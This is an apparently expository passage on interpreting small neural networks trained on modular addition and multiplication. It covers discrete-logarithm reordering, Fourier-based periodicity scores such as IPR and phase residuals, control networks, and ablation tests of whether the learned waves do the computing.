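To multiply two numbers modulo 7, one adds their discrete logarithms modulo 6. For example, 4 and 5 have logarithms 4 and 5, which sum to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 is 6 modulo 7.

Here is the map that multiplication requires of the output unit for answer 2, first in the usual order and then in the order of the logarithms:

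```
      usual order              logarithm order

     1 2 3 4 5 6              1 3 2 6 4 5
 1   . # . . . .          1   . . # . . .
 2   # . . . . .          3   . # . . . .
 3   . . # . . .          2   # . . . . .
 4   . . . # . .          6   . . . . . #
 5   . . . . . #          4   . . . . # .
 6   . . . . # .          5   . . . # . .
```

The two maps contain the same six pairs, but only the second has the wrapped diagonal that we know from addition.

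The formula for multiplication is the addition formula with logarithms in place of the numbers and $p-1$ in place of $p$. For a prime $p$ with generator $g$,

$$U_{km}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k\log_g m}{p-1}+a_k\Bigr),\qquad W_{qk}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k\log_g q}{p-1}+a_k+b_k\Bigr),$$

and $V_{kn}$ is like $U_{km}$ with phase $b_k$. Zero has no logarithm, so one extra hidden unit handles it. This unit has weight 1 from a 0 in either input and weight 1 to answer 0, and all its other weights are zero. The remaining units ignore the number 0, and a common factor scales them so that the right answer gets a logit of about 1. Anyone copying the formula should note that the exponent of this factor appears with the wrong sign in the main text of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, although the derivation in the appendix has it right. With the misprinted factor, noise from the other units would swamp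 the unit for zero.

For $p=7$, a unit of frequency 1 and phase 0 has these input weights for the numbers 1 to 6:

1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.

In logarithm order, the values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which form a single clean wave. In the usual order, with a 0 in front for the number 0, the discrete Fourier transform gives strengths of 0.29, 0.46 and 0.75 at the three frequencies. By a classical result in number theory on Gauss sums, a wave in logarithm order has equal strength at all the ordinary frequencies when averaged over phases. So under the ordinary Fourier transform, a network full of clean multiplication waves appears to use every frequency at once.

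In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and analysed the weights in the usual order. They found that multiplication uses all frequencies equally, unlike addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the analysis in both the usual order and logarithm order on a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. He counted a hidden unit as clean if more than 85 per cent of its Fourier energy lay at one frequency. None of the 512 units was clean in the usual order, but 496 were in logarithm order. The activation maps also changed from apparent noise to diagonal stripes.

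Nguyen lists *Grokking Modular Polynomials* among the papers that missed this, but that paper reorders the weights before measuring how periodic they are. Mallinar and colleagues had also found hidden stripes in 2024, for multiplication modulo 61. In Nguyen's follow-up runs, about 80 per cent of random starts led to the same mechanism, so the formula may not describe every network that learns to multiply.

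Reordering can also create spurious patterns. Sorting any list of weights by size produces a smooth slope, and a researcher who tried enough orderings would eventually find something like a wave. The logarithm order avoids this problem because the task fixes it in advance and it is the same for every unit. The researcher still has 32 generators to choose from when $p=97$, but changing the generator only renames the frequencies, so this choice can't create a wave. One can check the method by applying the logarithm order to a network trained on addition, where it should break up the waves.

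### When the formula is at fault

A visible mismatch can also come from the constructed pattern. Gromov's formula for the task $(m+n)^2$ modulo $p$, for example, gives answer $q$ the output weights for the square root of $q$, but most squares have two roots. With $p = 97$, both 10 and 87 square to 3, and the formula can use only one of them.

The activation maps show that the constructed network covers only one of each pair of roots. A condition such as $m+n=10$ modulo 97 appears as two separate lines, one where the ordinary sum is 10 and one where it is 107. The constructed map for an answer like 3 has only these two lines. The map of the network trained with AdamW has four, because it also covers the other root, with ordinary sums of 87 and 184. The constructed network's accuracy is about 51 per cent, as expected, because the formula handles the sum 0 and one of each pair of roots, which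 makes 49 of the 97 possible sums.

The trained network covers both roots, and the formula is incomplete. Without knowing the accuracy, a researcher might have concluded that the network had learned something other than the intended function. Researchers should therefore check the constructed weights on every pair before using them as a reference.

The repair is simple. The output layer only adds, so we can give each answer the waves of all its roots,

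$$W_{qk}=\sum_{r^2\equiv q}\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi kr}{p}+c_k\Bigr),$$

with zero weights for answers that have no root. The logit of $q$ is then the sum of the logits that an addition network would give to its roots. One of these is high whenever $m+n$ is either root, so the map has all four lines. The noise is about 1.4 times as large with two roots as with one, so the network has to be somewhat wider. The same repair works for any function of the sum, invertible or not. Trained networks have no trouble with such functions either: in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, one reached 100 per cent test accuracy on $(2m+3n)^4$ modulo 97, where every nonzero answer that occurs has four roots.

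### Controls, and which units to show

A researcher who sorts units by frequency, fits curves to them and reorders their weights should also apply the same steps to a network that cannot add. Liu used two such networks as controls. One still had its random starting weights. The other had been trained on a table of random answers, which it memorised but could not extend to unseen pairs because the answers followed no rule. He plotted the weight matrices and activation maps of both with the same methods he used for the addition network, and describes the results as complete noise.

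The untrained network is a control for patterns that come from the analysis, and the random table is a control for patterns that any successful training would leave behind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the first kind of control should be standard in the field. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people and, using the usual statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper lists several interpretability methods that likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

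These controls don't catch every failure. A network that had only memorised its examples, like Pearce and colleagues' small periodic model, would pass this comparison with noise even though it couldn't add.

The most tempting mistake is to show only the cleanest units. In a layer of 512 units with random weights and $p=23$, the average unit has 27 per cent of its variance in its strongest wave, but the best unit will have about 60 per cent, which may look convincing in a small plot. For $p=97$, the best unit would have only about 20 per cent.

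Showing only the clean units can mislead even when those units are real. In the networks that Doshi and colleagues trained with partly random labels, some units had wavy weights and others had jagged ones. They found evidence that the wavy units did the adding and the jagged ones stored the wrong labels, so a figure with only the wavy units would have hidden the part of the network that memorised. Liu avoids this by showing the activation maps of all the hidden units in one grid. If there is no room for all of them, one can show units chosen at random, or the best, median and worst units.

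Colour scales can also mislead. If the software stretches every map to its own full range, a unit with almost no effect looks as strong as one that determines the answer, and the noise in an untrained network gets the same contrast as the diagonals in a trained one. To avoid this, one can bring the trained and constructed networks to the same overall size, then use a common scale for all the output maps. The input scale of hidden units is arbitrary, so one can first rescale every unit's input weights to the same size and multiply its output weights by the factor that keeps the logits unchanged. The size of the output weights then indicates how much each unit contributes.

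## Measuring how closely the patterns match

Most papers score a weight pattern with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is high when one frequency dominates and low when many frequencies have similar strength. Gromov took it from physics, where it measures whether a wave is concentrated in a few places or spread over many.

To compute it, take the strengths $A_1,\dots,A_K$ of the $K=(p-1)/2$ frequencies and leave out the average. The square of each strength, divided by the sum of all the squares, is that frequency's share of the pattern's variance. The IPR is the sum of the squared shares:

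$$s_k=\frac{A_k^2}{\sum_j A_j^2},\qquad \text{IPR}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^2 .$$

A pure cosine has a single share of 1, so its IPR is 1. A pattern made of two waves of equal height has two shares of one half, so its IPR is 0.5. In general, $n$ waves of equal height give an IPR of $1/n$, so the inverse of the IPR is roughly the number of frequencies in a pattern.

Random weights have an average IPR of $2/(K+1)$, or $4/(p+1)$, which is 0.04 for $p=97$, 0.17 for $p=23$ and 0.5 for $p=7$. The jagged list of seven weights with strengths 0.37, 0.72 and 0.27 has an IPR of 0.55, which is close to the average for random weights at that size.

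### Why scores from different papers disagree

The usual software for the discrete Fourier transform returns $p$ complex numbers instead of $K$ strengths. A wave of frequency $k$ then appears twice, at $k$ and at $p-k$, with half its variance in each place. A researcher who merges the two entries gets an IPR of 1 for a pure cosine, and one who counts them apart gets 0.5. Every other score is halved too:

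| Weight pattern | Entries merged | Entries counted apart |
|---|---|---|
| one cosine | 1 | 0.5 |
| two cosines, one a third as high as the other | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| two cosines of equal height | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| random weights, $p=97$ | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| random weights, $p=11$ | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Both conventions are in use. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, count a frequency's two entries separately, so a single frequency scores 0.5 and unstructured weights score 0.02 to 0.03. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the constructed weights a score of 1, which requires merging the entries. He et al. expand the weights into separate cosine and sine coefficients. Computing the IPR directly from those coefficients would give a pure wave a score between 0.5 and 1, depending on its phase.

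*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a mean IPR of 0.43 for a network that grokked modular addition and 0.53 for one that learned it steadily. The entries were probably merged, because 0.53 is above the maximum possible when they are counted separately. If so, a typical unit's strength is spread across about two frequencies. Had the entries been counted separately, 0.43 would be close to the maximum and the units would be almost pure waves.

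The largest share always lies between the IPR and its square root. A merged score of 0.43 therefore means that the strongest wave accounts for 43 to 66 per cent of the variance, and a score of 0.9 means that it accounts for 90 to 95 per cent.

A pattern's average height can also distort the score. It has nothing to do with how periodic the pattern is, but leaving it in the sum counts it as an extra frequency, so a cosine that oscillates around 1 instead of 0 would score 0.56. Anyone copying the formula from *Grokking Modular Polynomials* should use the version for addition, because the version for the input weights of multiplication networks has different exponents, apparently by mistake.

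### IPRs of trained networks

Gromov averages the IPR over all hidden units and plots the average over the course of training, with the constructed network's value as a dashed line. The trained network's average levels off below that line. He attributes the gap to leftover noise in the weights and reports that more training and more data make it smaller.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* averages the IPR over all the weight patterns of a unit and shows the distribution of these scores before and after training. One network, with 5,000 units, added four numbers modulo 11. The other, with 500 units, multiplied modulo 97, and its weights were put in logarithm order before scoring. Both networks trained on half the possible examples, and in both the scores rose to values typical of periodic weights.

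The multiplication result is the stronger evidence because random weights score only 0.04 at $p=97$. At $p=11$ there are only five frequencies and random weights score 0.33, so the same final score would be weaker evidence.

The distribution of IPR across units is more informative than the average. At $p=97$, a layer in which half the units are perfect waves and half are noise has an average IPR of 0.52, almost the same as a very different layer in which every unit mixes two equal waves.

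### Phase residuals

Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its strength, so the IPR does not depend on phases. Suppose we replace every output phase in Gromov's constructed network, with 500 units and $p=97$, with a random one. All the patterns are still perfect cosines, and the average IPR is still 1. But the useful waves, which used to add up to 250 at the right answer, now typically add up to about 8, while the noise is about 22, so the network can do no better than guess.

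We therefore need a second measure, the phase residual

$$\delta_k=a_k+b_k-c_k ,$$

taken as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. It is zero when the unit obeys the phase condition. If the inputs share their weights, it becomes $2a_k-c_k$. All three phases have to belong to the same frequency, so a unit whose input and output patterns peak at different frequencies has no residual. In Swaroop's ReLU networks for $p=97$, the three peaks agreed in 96 per cent of the units.

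A residual of $\delta_k$ multiplies the unit's useful contribution by $\cos\delta_k$. The average of this cosine over all units is a convenient summary, since it is 1 for perfect phases, about 0 for random ones, and otherwise the fraction of the signal that is left. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the fractions are:

| Typical residual | Signal left |
|---|---|
| 3° | 99.9% |
| 10° | 98% |
| 30° | 87% |
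| 60° | 58% |

A wide network can tolerate quite imprecise phases. At 500 units, the constructed network's signal is nearly eight times the noise in the difference between two logits, and it would still be nearly seven times the noise if the phases had residuals of 30 degrees.

Gromov shows the residuals of trained networks as histograms. They peak strongly at zero, and more sharply for AdamW than for plain gradient descent, so he concludes that AdamW comes closer to the constructed weights. Swaroop reports a circular correlation (a correlation adapted to angles) of 0.9986 between $c_k$ and $a_k+b_k$ for the clearly periodic units of 15 networks, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 3 degrees. A correlation would miss an error that is the same in every unit, but Swaroop also plots the phases against each other, and the points lie on the expected line.

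He and colleagues average $|\sin\delta_k|$ instead, which is 0 for perfect phases and 0.64 for random ones. However, it is also 0 when the residual is 180 degrees and the unit pushes against the right answer. This probably does no harm in their case, since they found that training moves the residuals towards 0, but the cosine is safer in an unfamiliar network.

It also matters which units go into the score. Swaroop selects them with a periodicity score, the strength of the strongest frequency divided by the mean strength. Random weights score 2 to 3, a pure cosine would score 48 at $p=97$, and Swaroop's cutoff is 7.5. If the rest of the pattern is noise, this cutoff admits units with little more than half their variance in one wave. When Swaroop trained on wrong labels, the correlation among the selected units stayed at 0.996 or higher at every noise level, but fewer and fewer units passed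 the cutoff. A good score for selected units therefore needs to come with their number. (Whether the network can do without the others is a question for the next section.)

### How much of a pattern a cosine explains

Another common measure is $R^2$, the share of a pattern's variance that a fitted curve accounts for. For a single weight pattern and the best-fitting cosine, it equals the largest share $s_k$, so it adds little to the Fourier analysis.

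It becomes more useful if the cosine is a prediction. Take the frequency and the two input phases from a trained unit, compute the output phase from the phase condition, and fit only the height of this wave to the trained output weights. Then

$$R^2=s\cos^2\delta ,$$

where $s$ is the share of that frequency in the output pattern. An output pattern with 95 per cent of its variance in the right frequency and a residual of 10 degrees gets 0.92. This one number tests both the wave and the phase condition, provided that the fitted height is positive. Random weights would score about $1/(p-1)$, or 1 per cent for $p=97$, compared with 9 per cent when one is free to choose the best frequency and phase afterwards.

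A low $R^2$ can come from noise or from a regular pattern that isn't a cosine. The best cosine explains only 81 per cent of the variance in a perfect square wave, whose IPR is about 0.67. Swaroop's ReLU networks have input weights close to square waves, so their units would look imperfect by either measure even without noise. Subtracting the cosine helps distinguish the two cases, because noise is spread over all frequencies, while the remainder of a square wave is concentrated at three, five and seven times the main frequency.

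McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted waves to a much wider range of networks. They trained transformers and ordinary networks of one to four layers, with many different settings. They fitted the hidden units' activation maps, taken before the activation function, rather than the weights. Their model of a unit, which they call a "simple neuron", is the one in Gromov's formula.

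In networks of every depth, the input waves fit the first-layer units very well. Narrow networks are a partial exception because many of their units have a second, weaker frequency, so a sum of two waves fits them better. The second frequency becomes rarer as width increases, so the single-frequency formula describes wide networks better than narrow ones, even when both add correctly.

Deeper layers of transformers don't fit this model because their units also contain waves in the sum $m+n$, which the formula for a single hidden layer has only after the activation function. This is expected, since these units receive inputs that earlier layers have already combined. McCracken and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of waves in $m$, in $n$ and in $m+n$. A researcher who fitted only the first two would get a low $R^2$ and might wrongly conclude that the layer had no periodic structure.

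They also found a few units in very wide networks whose waves repeat a half-integer number of times, such as 3½. A sine can fit such a wave perfectly if its frequency can take any value. The discrete Fourier transform uses only whole-number frequencies, so it spreads the wave over several of them, and the IPR is about one third.

### Balance across the hidden units

The scores so far apply to one unit at a time, but the unwanted waves cancel only if the phases are well spread across units. He et al. tested this spread in their 512-unit network for $p=23$. They took the units of one frequency, multiplied each input phase by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and averaged the cosines and sines of the results. All the averages were close to zero.

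For a network with squaring and shared input weights, only the doubled and quadrupled phases matter, because these phases remain in the unwanted waves. With separate input weights, one should average the eight leftover phases from Gromov's derivation, such as $2a_k+2b_k$ and $a_k-b_k$.

"Close to zero" needs a reference value here too. With 512 units and 11 frequencies, each frequency has about 47 units, and 47 independent random phases would leave an average of about 0.13. A smaller value would mean that the learned phases cancel better than chance. He and colleagues describe these phases as independent and uniform, while Gromov writes that they are not independent, and this comparison would help settle that small disagreement.

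The units should also have similar strengths, because a few very strong ones would leave too few waves to cancel each other. He and colleagues plot the heights of all the input and output waves and find them nearly equal. To put a number on this, one can use the idea behind the IPR again. If $g_k$ is the height of unit $k$'s useful wave, the network cancels noise about as well as one with

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_k g_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}$$

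equal units. For example, if half of 500 units are three times as strong as the rest, they are worth 400 equal ones. With squaring, $g_k$ is proportional to the product of the unit's two input heights and its output height. (The condition that He and colleagues print squares the output height instead of the input height, which looks like a slip.)

### Counting exact matches

These measures all give a degree of resemblance. Tian (2025), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, applies a stricter test by counting how many of the solutions found by training belong to a family of exact constructions.

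Tian studies the same squaring network with separate inputs, trained to minimise the squared error. The error depends on the weights only through certain sums over the hidden units. Each term is the product of three Fourier coefficients, two from the input weights and one from the output weights. One of these sums measures the useful wave for a given frequency and should equal 1. The others measure unwanted waves, and if they are all 0, the network is exact. He shows that six hidden units per frequency are enough for this.

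Four units with input phases $(a,b)$ of (0°, 0°), (90°, −90°), (0°, −90°) and (90°, 180°), and output phases $a+b$, cancel seven of the eight unwanted waves. The eighth remains and depends only on the answer $q$, so it biases the output towards some answers whatever the inputs are. In Tian's mixed construction, one frequency has six units, whose output weights contain small extra waves that cancel these leftovers from all the other frequencies. These six units would have an IPR below 1 even though the network is exact.

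Tian then trained networks of 512 units with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that contribute little. He used five random starts for each of three values of $p$. For every frequency, he counted the units that were still active and searched exhaustively for a way to factor their weights into the building blocks of his constructions. Every frequency had either four or six active units. The table shows which constructions the factorable groups matched:

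| | $p=23$ | $p=71$ | $p=127$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in five networks | 55 | 175 | 315 |
| Four units | 47% | 73% | 83% |
| Six units with the extra output waves | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| Six units without them | 40% | 21% | 14% |
| No known construction | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Tian's summary is that around 95 per cent of solutions match exactly, which is close to the worst case in his data. At $p=23$, 5.7 per cent of the six-unit groups could not be factored, and at $p=127$, 1.5 per cent of the four-unit groups could not. Every group in the other categories could be factored.

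Tian's count shows that the trained weights have the structure of an exact solution, within a small numerical error. He counts one group of units for one frequency as a solution, not a whole network. He ignores differences in normalisation and mirror-image versions of the same waves, and the constructions have free parameters that can be set to match the trained weights. The remaining error is below 0.3 per cent of the size of the solution for four-unit groups, but up to about 5 per cent for six-unit groups.

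The strongest evidence is the number of six-unit groups with extra output waves, which nobody fitted. The mixed construction needs one such group per network, however many frequencies there are, and the percentages in the table work out to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 per network.

Tian's result also changes which constructed weights make the best reference. Training these networks with weight decay sorted the phases into small exact sets, so random phases, the seemingly natural choice, are a worse reference for them. At $p=23$, only 44 to 66 of the 512 units can have been active, while all 512 units in He and colleagues' network for the same $p$ have waves of similar height. A researcher should therefore count the active units per frequency before choosing a reference.

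The theory also allows exact solutions that never appeared in training. Within the families that did appear, the free parameters clustered around symmetrical values. Tian leaves the reasons for this open.

### When to measure

The scores keep changing long after the network has stopped making mistakes. Gromov's average IPR rises slowly at first, speeds up around the time of grokking, and rises fastest after the network has reached 100 per cent on the test pairs, before eventually levelling off. Stopping training at perfect accuracy would therefore give a much poorer match than continuing.

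Mehendale and Chopra trained a squaring network of 128 units on addition modulo 97 from 15 random starts. Its hidden units became periodic while test accuracy rose from 37 per cent at step 10,000 to 95 per cent at about step 12,600. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, when accuracy could improve only slightly, the median margin rose from 0.105 to 0.470.

They also found that the IPR rises in networks that never learn to add. A rising IPR is therefore not evidence that a network is about to generalise, and an IPR measured early in training is of little use without knowing how high it rises in a network that only memorises.

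In the network of He and colleagues, weight decay does much to make the waves purer. After the memorising stage, the strongest frequency in each unit keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss falls sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay is the main influence on training and slowly raises test accuracy to 100 per cent. The frequency and phase scores therefore partly depend on how long weight decay has acted on the weights.

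Waiting for the training loss to level off does not solve the problem either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During this period the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent and the networks kept answering every training pair correctly, but their accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent.

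They tracked a score they call the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the hidden units' variation, across all input pairs, that depends only on the sum $m+n$. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.115 in every run, which still looks low for a network that adds.

However, even perfect units can't score anywhere near 1. Squaring a sum of two cosines gives waves in $m+n$ and $m-n$ of height 1 and waves in $2m$ and $2n$ of height ½. The wave in $m+n$ then has

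$$\frac{1}{1+1+\frac14+\frac14}=\frac25$$

of the variation, which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give as the score of the network with the largest possible margin. That value applies to squaring. For ReLU units with perfect cosines as input weights, the same calculation gives about 0.114, almost exactly what the trained networks reached. Perfect square waves would score 0.111, so the Fourier fraction can hardly distinguish the two shapes. For any such measure, one should first compute the value for constructed weights with the same activation function.

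The input and output weights may also develop at different times. At regular intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted new output weights to the current hidden units, using only the training pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90 per cent by update 6,500 in every run with the fitted weights, but only between updates 9,600 and 11,700 with the networks' own output weights. Averaging the scores for a unit's input and output patterns would hide such a delay, so it is better to plot them separately.

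These runs used an unusual optimiser that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss is flat. In deeper networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced the update for the hidden weights with a more ordinary gradient step. The networks still learned to add, but the training loss kept falling while they learned.

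## Testing whether the matched patterns do the computing

A network can contain a clean wave that hardly affects its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found six frequencies in its input weights. Only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered significantly in the later steps, but a periodicity score for the input weights would count the sixth as well. Conversely, the part of the weights that doesn't fit the formula may hold stored answers or a correction that the network needs.

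To find out which parts matter, a researcher has to change them and see what happens to the answers. The interventions below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Keeping only the waves

For the standard network, one can replace each trained unit with its constructed partner. The partner has the same frequency and input phases as the unit, the phase condition sets its output phase, and its heights are fitted. One then runs the new network on every pair. If the loss stays the same or falls, the network does not need the remainder to add.

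If the loss rises, the remainder does something useful, though not necessarily memorisation. In some of Tian's exact solutions, six units have small extra output waves that cancel errors from the other units, and pure cosines would lack these waves. Similarly, when He et al. started ReLU units with a single frequency, training added weaker waves to the input weights at three and five times that frequency.

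Nanda and colleagues made their replacements later in the network, in the values of the hidden units and the logits. They trained their transformer, which has 512 hidden ReLU units, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. Its loss on unseen pairs was $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| replace 433 hidden units' values with a fitted formula in one frequency | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
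| keep only the waves in $m+n$ at the five frequencies in every hidden unit | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| replace all logits with five fitted cosines in $m+n-q$ | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

The fitted formula in the first row adds waves in $m$ and $n$ to products of two such waves, all at one frequency. The value of a squaring unit in Gromov's construction, $(\cos A+\cos B)^2$, has exactly this form. The 433 units are those for which the formula explains over 85 per cent of the variance. The other 79 kept their own values, so this row alone doesn't show whether the network depends on whatever those units do differently. The second row covers all 512 units and leaves much less room for an unexplained contribution.

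The last row uses only five adjustable numbers, one amplitude per frequency, to fit about 1.4 million logits. It explains 95 per cent of their variance, and the loss falls to about a fifth of its original value. The 5 per cent it leaves out was therefore, on balance, increasing the loss on unseen pairs.

Percentages exaggerate changes in the loss when it is this small. A loss of $2.4\times10^{-7}$ corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 20 between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, depending on how many other wrong answers have similar logits. Cutting the loss by 77 per cent, as in the second row, widens that gap by only about 1.5. The network was already answering correctly, and the replacements made it slightly more confident.

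### Removing the waves

A network could have two complete ways of adding and work with either one alone. The researcher therefore also has to remove the waves and keep everything else, to test whether the network's addition depends on them.

Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. The loss rose significantly when they removed each of the five key frequencies, but for none of the other 51. Those 51 serve as a control, because they show that removing just any frequency is not enough to cause this rise.

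A small calculation shows why a network needs several frequencies. Suppose each of the five waves has height 1. The right answer then gets a logit of 5, and a wrong answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4, mainly because the wave of frequency 35 is almost at its lowest point there. Without frequency 35, the two logits are 4 and 2.4. The right answer still has the higher logit, but the gap shrinks from 3.6 to 1.6. Removing a single frequency can therefore raise the loss a lot without causing many mistakes.

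The researchers repeated the test on four networks trained from other random starts, each with three or four key frequencies. The original loss was about $2\times10^{-7}$. It rose to between 6.5 and 11 when they removed all the key frequencies, and fell to about $6\times10^{-8}$ when they kept only those frequencies.

Waves in the logits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because if the logit of $q$ depends only on how far $q$ is from $m+n$, it is a sum of waves in $m+n-q$, whatever happens inside the network. This is true even of a complete stored table with 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Such a table has equal strength at all 56 frequencies, and removing five of them would lower the right answer's logit only from 1 to 0.91, still far above the rest. The trained networks differ from the table in how much they depend on a few frequencies.

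Intervening on the hidden layer gives more evidence about how the network computes its logits. Because of the output weights, the logits depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the 512 hidden values, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten sums, the loss halved to $1.2\times10^{-7}$. When they removed only these sums, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

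### Stored answers during training

Most of these losses measure how well a trained network handles unseen pairs, where stored answers cannot help. Measuring how much the network relies on stored answers requires testing it on the training pairs as well.

Nanda and colleagues did this with two measures. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five key frequencies from the logits. If the network has stored its answers, their effect on the logits should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely change this loss. The restricted loss is the loss after removing all frequencies except the key ones.

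For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was answering the training pairs without the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network increasingly depended on the key frequencies for pairs it already answered correctly. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, between then and about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining stored answers.

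During the middle stage, the network already uses the waves, but the remainder still contributes part of the answer. A researcher who stopped training there and looked only at the waves would miss that part.

These measures require knowing the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues mention in a footnote a way to avoid this, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest.

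### Damage from the intervention itself

If removing part of a network raises its loss above that of equal probabilities, the excess measures variation in the remaining logits and does not show how much information the removed part held. When those logits vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, the network gives some wrong answers too much probability, and the expected loss is about 0.5 above that of equal probabilities. With 113 answers, equal probabilities give a loss of 4.73, so the expected loss is about 5.2, close to the 5.27 that Nanda and colleagues measured.

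Losses can be larger when the changed values pass through further steps. In the same transformer, setting the attention heads to zero gave a loss of 24.3. Some damage was inevitable because the attention heads bring the two numbers together. But the hidden units also received inputs unlike any in training, and the loss alone doesn't show how much of the damage came from that.

Replacing a part with its average value instead of zero reduces the problem. Nanda and colleagues tried both on a connection that bypasses the hidden layer. The loss rose to $9.1\times10^{-7}$ with zero and to $7.3\times10^{-7}$ with the average, and accuracy did not change in either case.

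In Gromov's construction, the value of a squaring unit averages 1 over all input pairs. This average adds a wave of height 1 to the logits that depends only on the answer $q$, while the unit's useful wave has a height of only 1/2. Setting the unit to zero removes both waves. If other units had been cancelling the larger wave, they now push the network towards certain answers whatever the inputs are. In Tian's networks, where groups of four or six units cancel each other's errors, deleting one unit would therefore do more harm than losing its useful wave alone. Setting the unit to its average instead of zero preserves the cancellation of the larger wave.

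Changes to the logits do not have this problem, because the network performs no further steps after them. They are the safest changes to interpret, but we learn the least from them about how the network works.

### Removing units by their periodicity

Deleting whole units tests whether different units do different jobs. Doshi and colleagues did this with their network, which had learned both to add and to reproduce random labels. They had trained it without weight decay on half of the 9,409 pairs, and about 1,650 of those training pairs had random labels.

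The units' IPRs fell into two clusters, one high and one low. To test whether the high-IPR units added and the low-IPR units stored the wrong labels, they deleted units one at a time, in two opposite orders:

| Order of deletion | Unseen pairs | Training pairs with correct labels | Training pairs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest IPR first | stays high | stays high | falls steadily |
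| highest IPR first | falls | falls | stays high |

With the low-IPR units gone, overall training accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent, the share of pairs with correct labels.

Removing units in only one order would have been much less convincing. If the network still handles unseen pairs after losing its low-IPR units, it may just have more units than it needs. By the earlier noise estimate, a constructed network of 500 units with random phases could lose half of them at random and still have a gap more than five times the noise. But the low-IPR units were not spare, because the network needed them to reproduce the random labels. When the high-IPR units were removed first, the network kept reproducing wrong labels after it had lost the ability to add, which confirms that the two groups have different functions.

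This also answers a question that periodicity cutoffs raise, at least for this network. The network needs its jagged units to reproduce the wrong labels, but not to add.

In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by a learned factor, to a network trained with 20 per cent random labels. The jagged, low-IPR units remained, but training reduced their influence by giving them smaller factors than the high-IPR units. The optimiser did not use IPR, so the correlation is independent evidence that IPR separates units with different functions.

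Deleting units by IPR does not test the phase condition, because the IPR ignores phases. It also doesn't show how the surviving units work together. It would be useful to try the same deletion on Swaroop's networks, which had periodic units with the right phases but failed on unseen pairs after training on wrong labels. If those networks began to add correctly once the jagged units were gone, the periodic units could already add, and the stored labels were interfering with their output. If the networks still failed, the periodic units were too few, too weak or too poorly balanced.

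### Swapping the activation function

The tests so far check whether the matched parts affect the network's output. A more demanding test is to use the construction to derive a prediction that would be unlikely to hold if the network had not learned it, then check that prediction.

The activation swap by He and colleagues allows such a test. They replaced ReLU in their trained network with eight other functions, which changes the hidden values drastically. With the absolute value, for example, every negative input gives a positive number instead of zero. If the network's answers depended on the particular values ReLU produces, most of the answers should change.

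The construction predicts which replacements will work. With shared input weights, the input to a hidden unit is again a product:

$$\cos A+\cos B=R\cos\theta,\qquad \theta=\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad R=2\cos\frac{\pi k(m-n)}{p}.$$

The angle $\theta$ contains the unit's input phase $a_k$ once and the output weights contain it twice, because $c_k=2a_k$, so the phases cancel only if the activation function produces a wave in $2\theta$. Waves in $\theta$, $3\theta$ or $4\theta$ keep a leftover phase, so they average out over units whose phases are well spread.

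An even function gives the same result for $x$ and $-x$. Moving $\theta$ by half a turn reverses the sign of $\cos\theta$ but leaves an even function of it unchanged, so the result contains only even multiples of $\theta$, normally including $2\theta$. An odd function changes sign when its input does, so its result can contain only odd multiples. For example, squaring gives $\cos^2\theta=\frac12+\frac12\cos2\theta$, and cubing gives $\cos^3\theta=\frac34\cos\theta+\frac14\cos3\theta$. Most functions are the sum of an even part and an odd part. ReLU's even part is $|x|/2$, which is why the trained network works.

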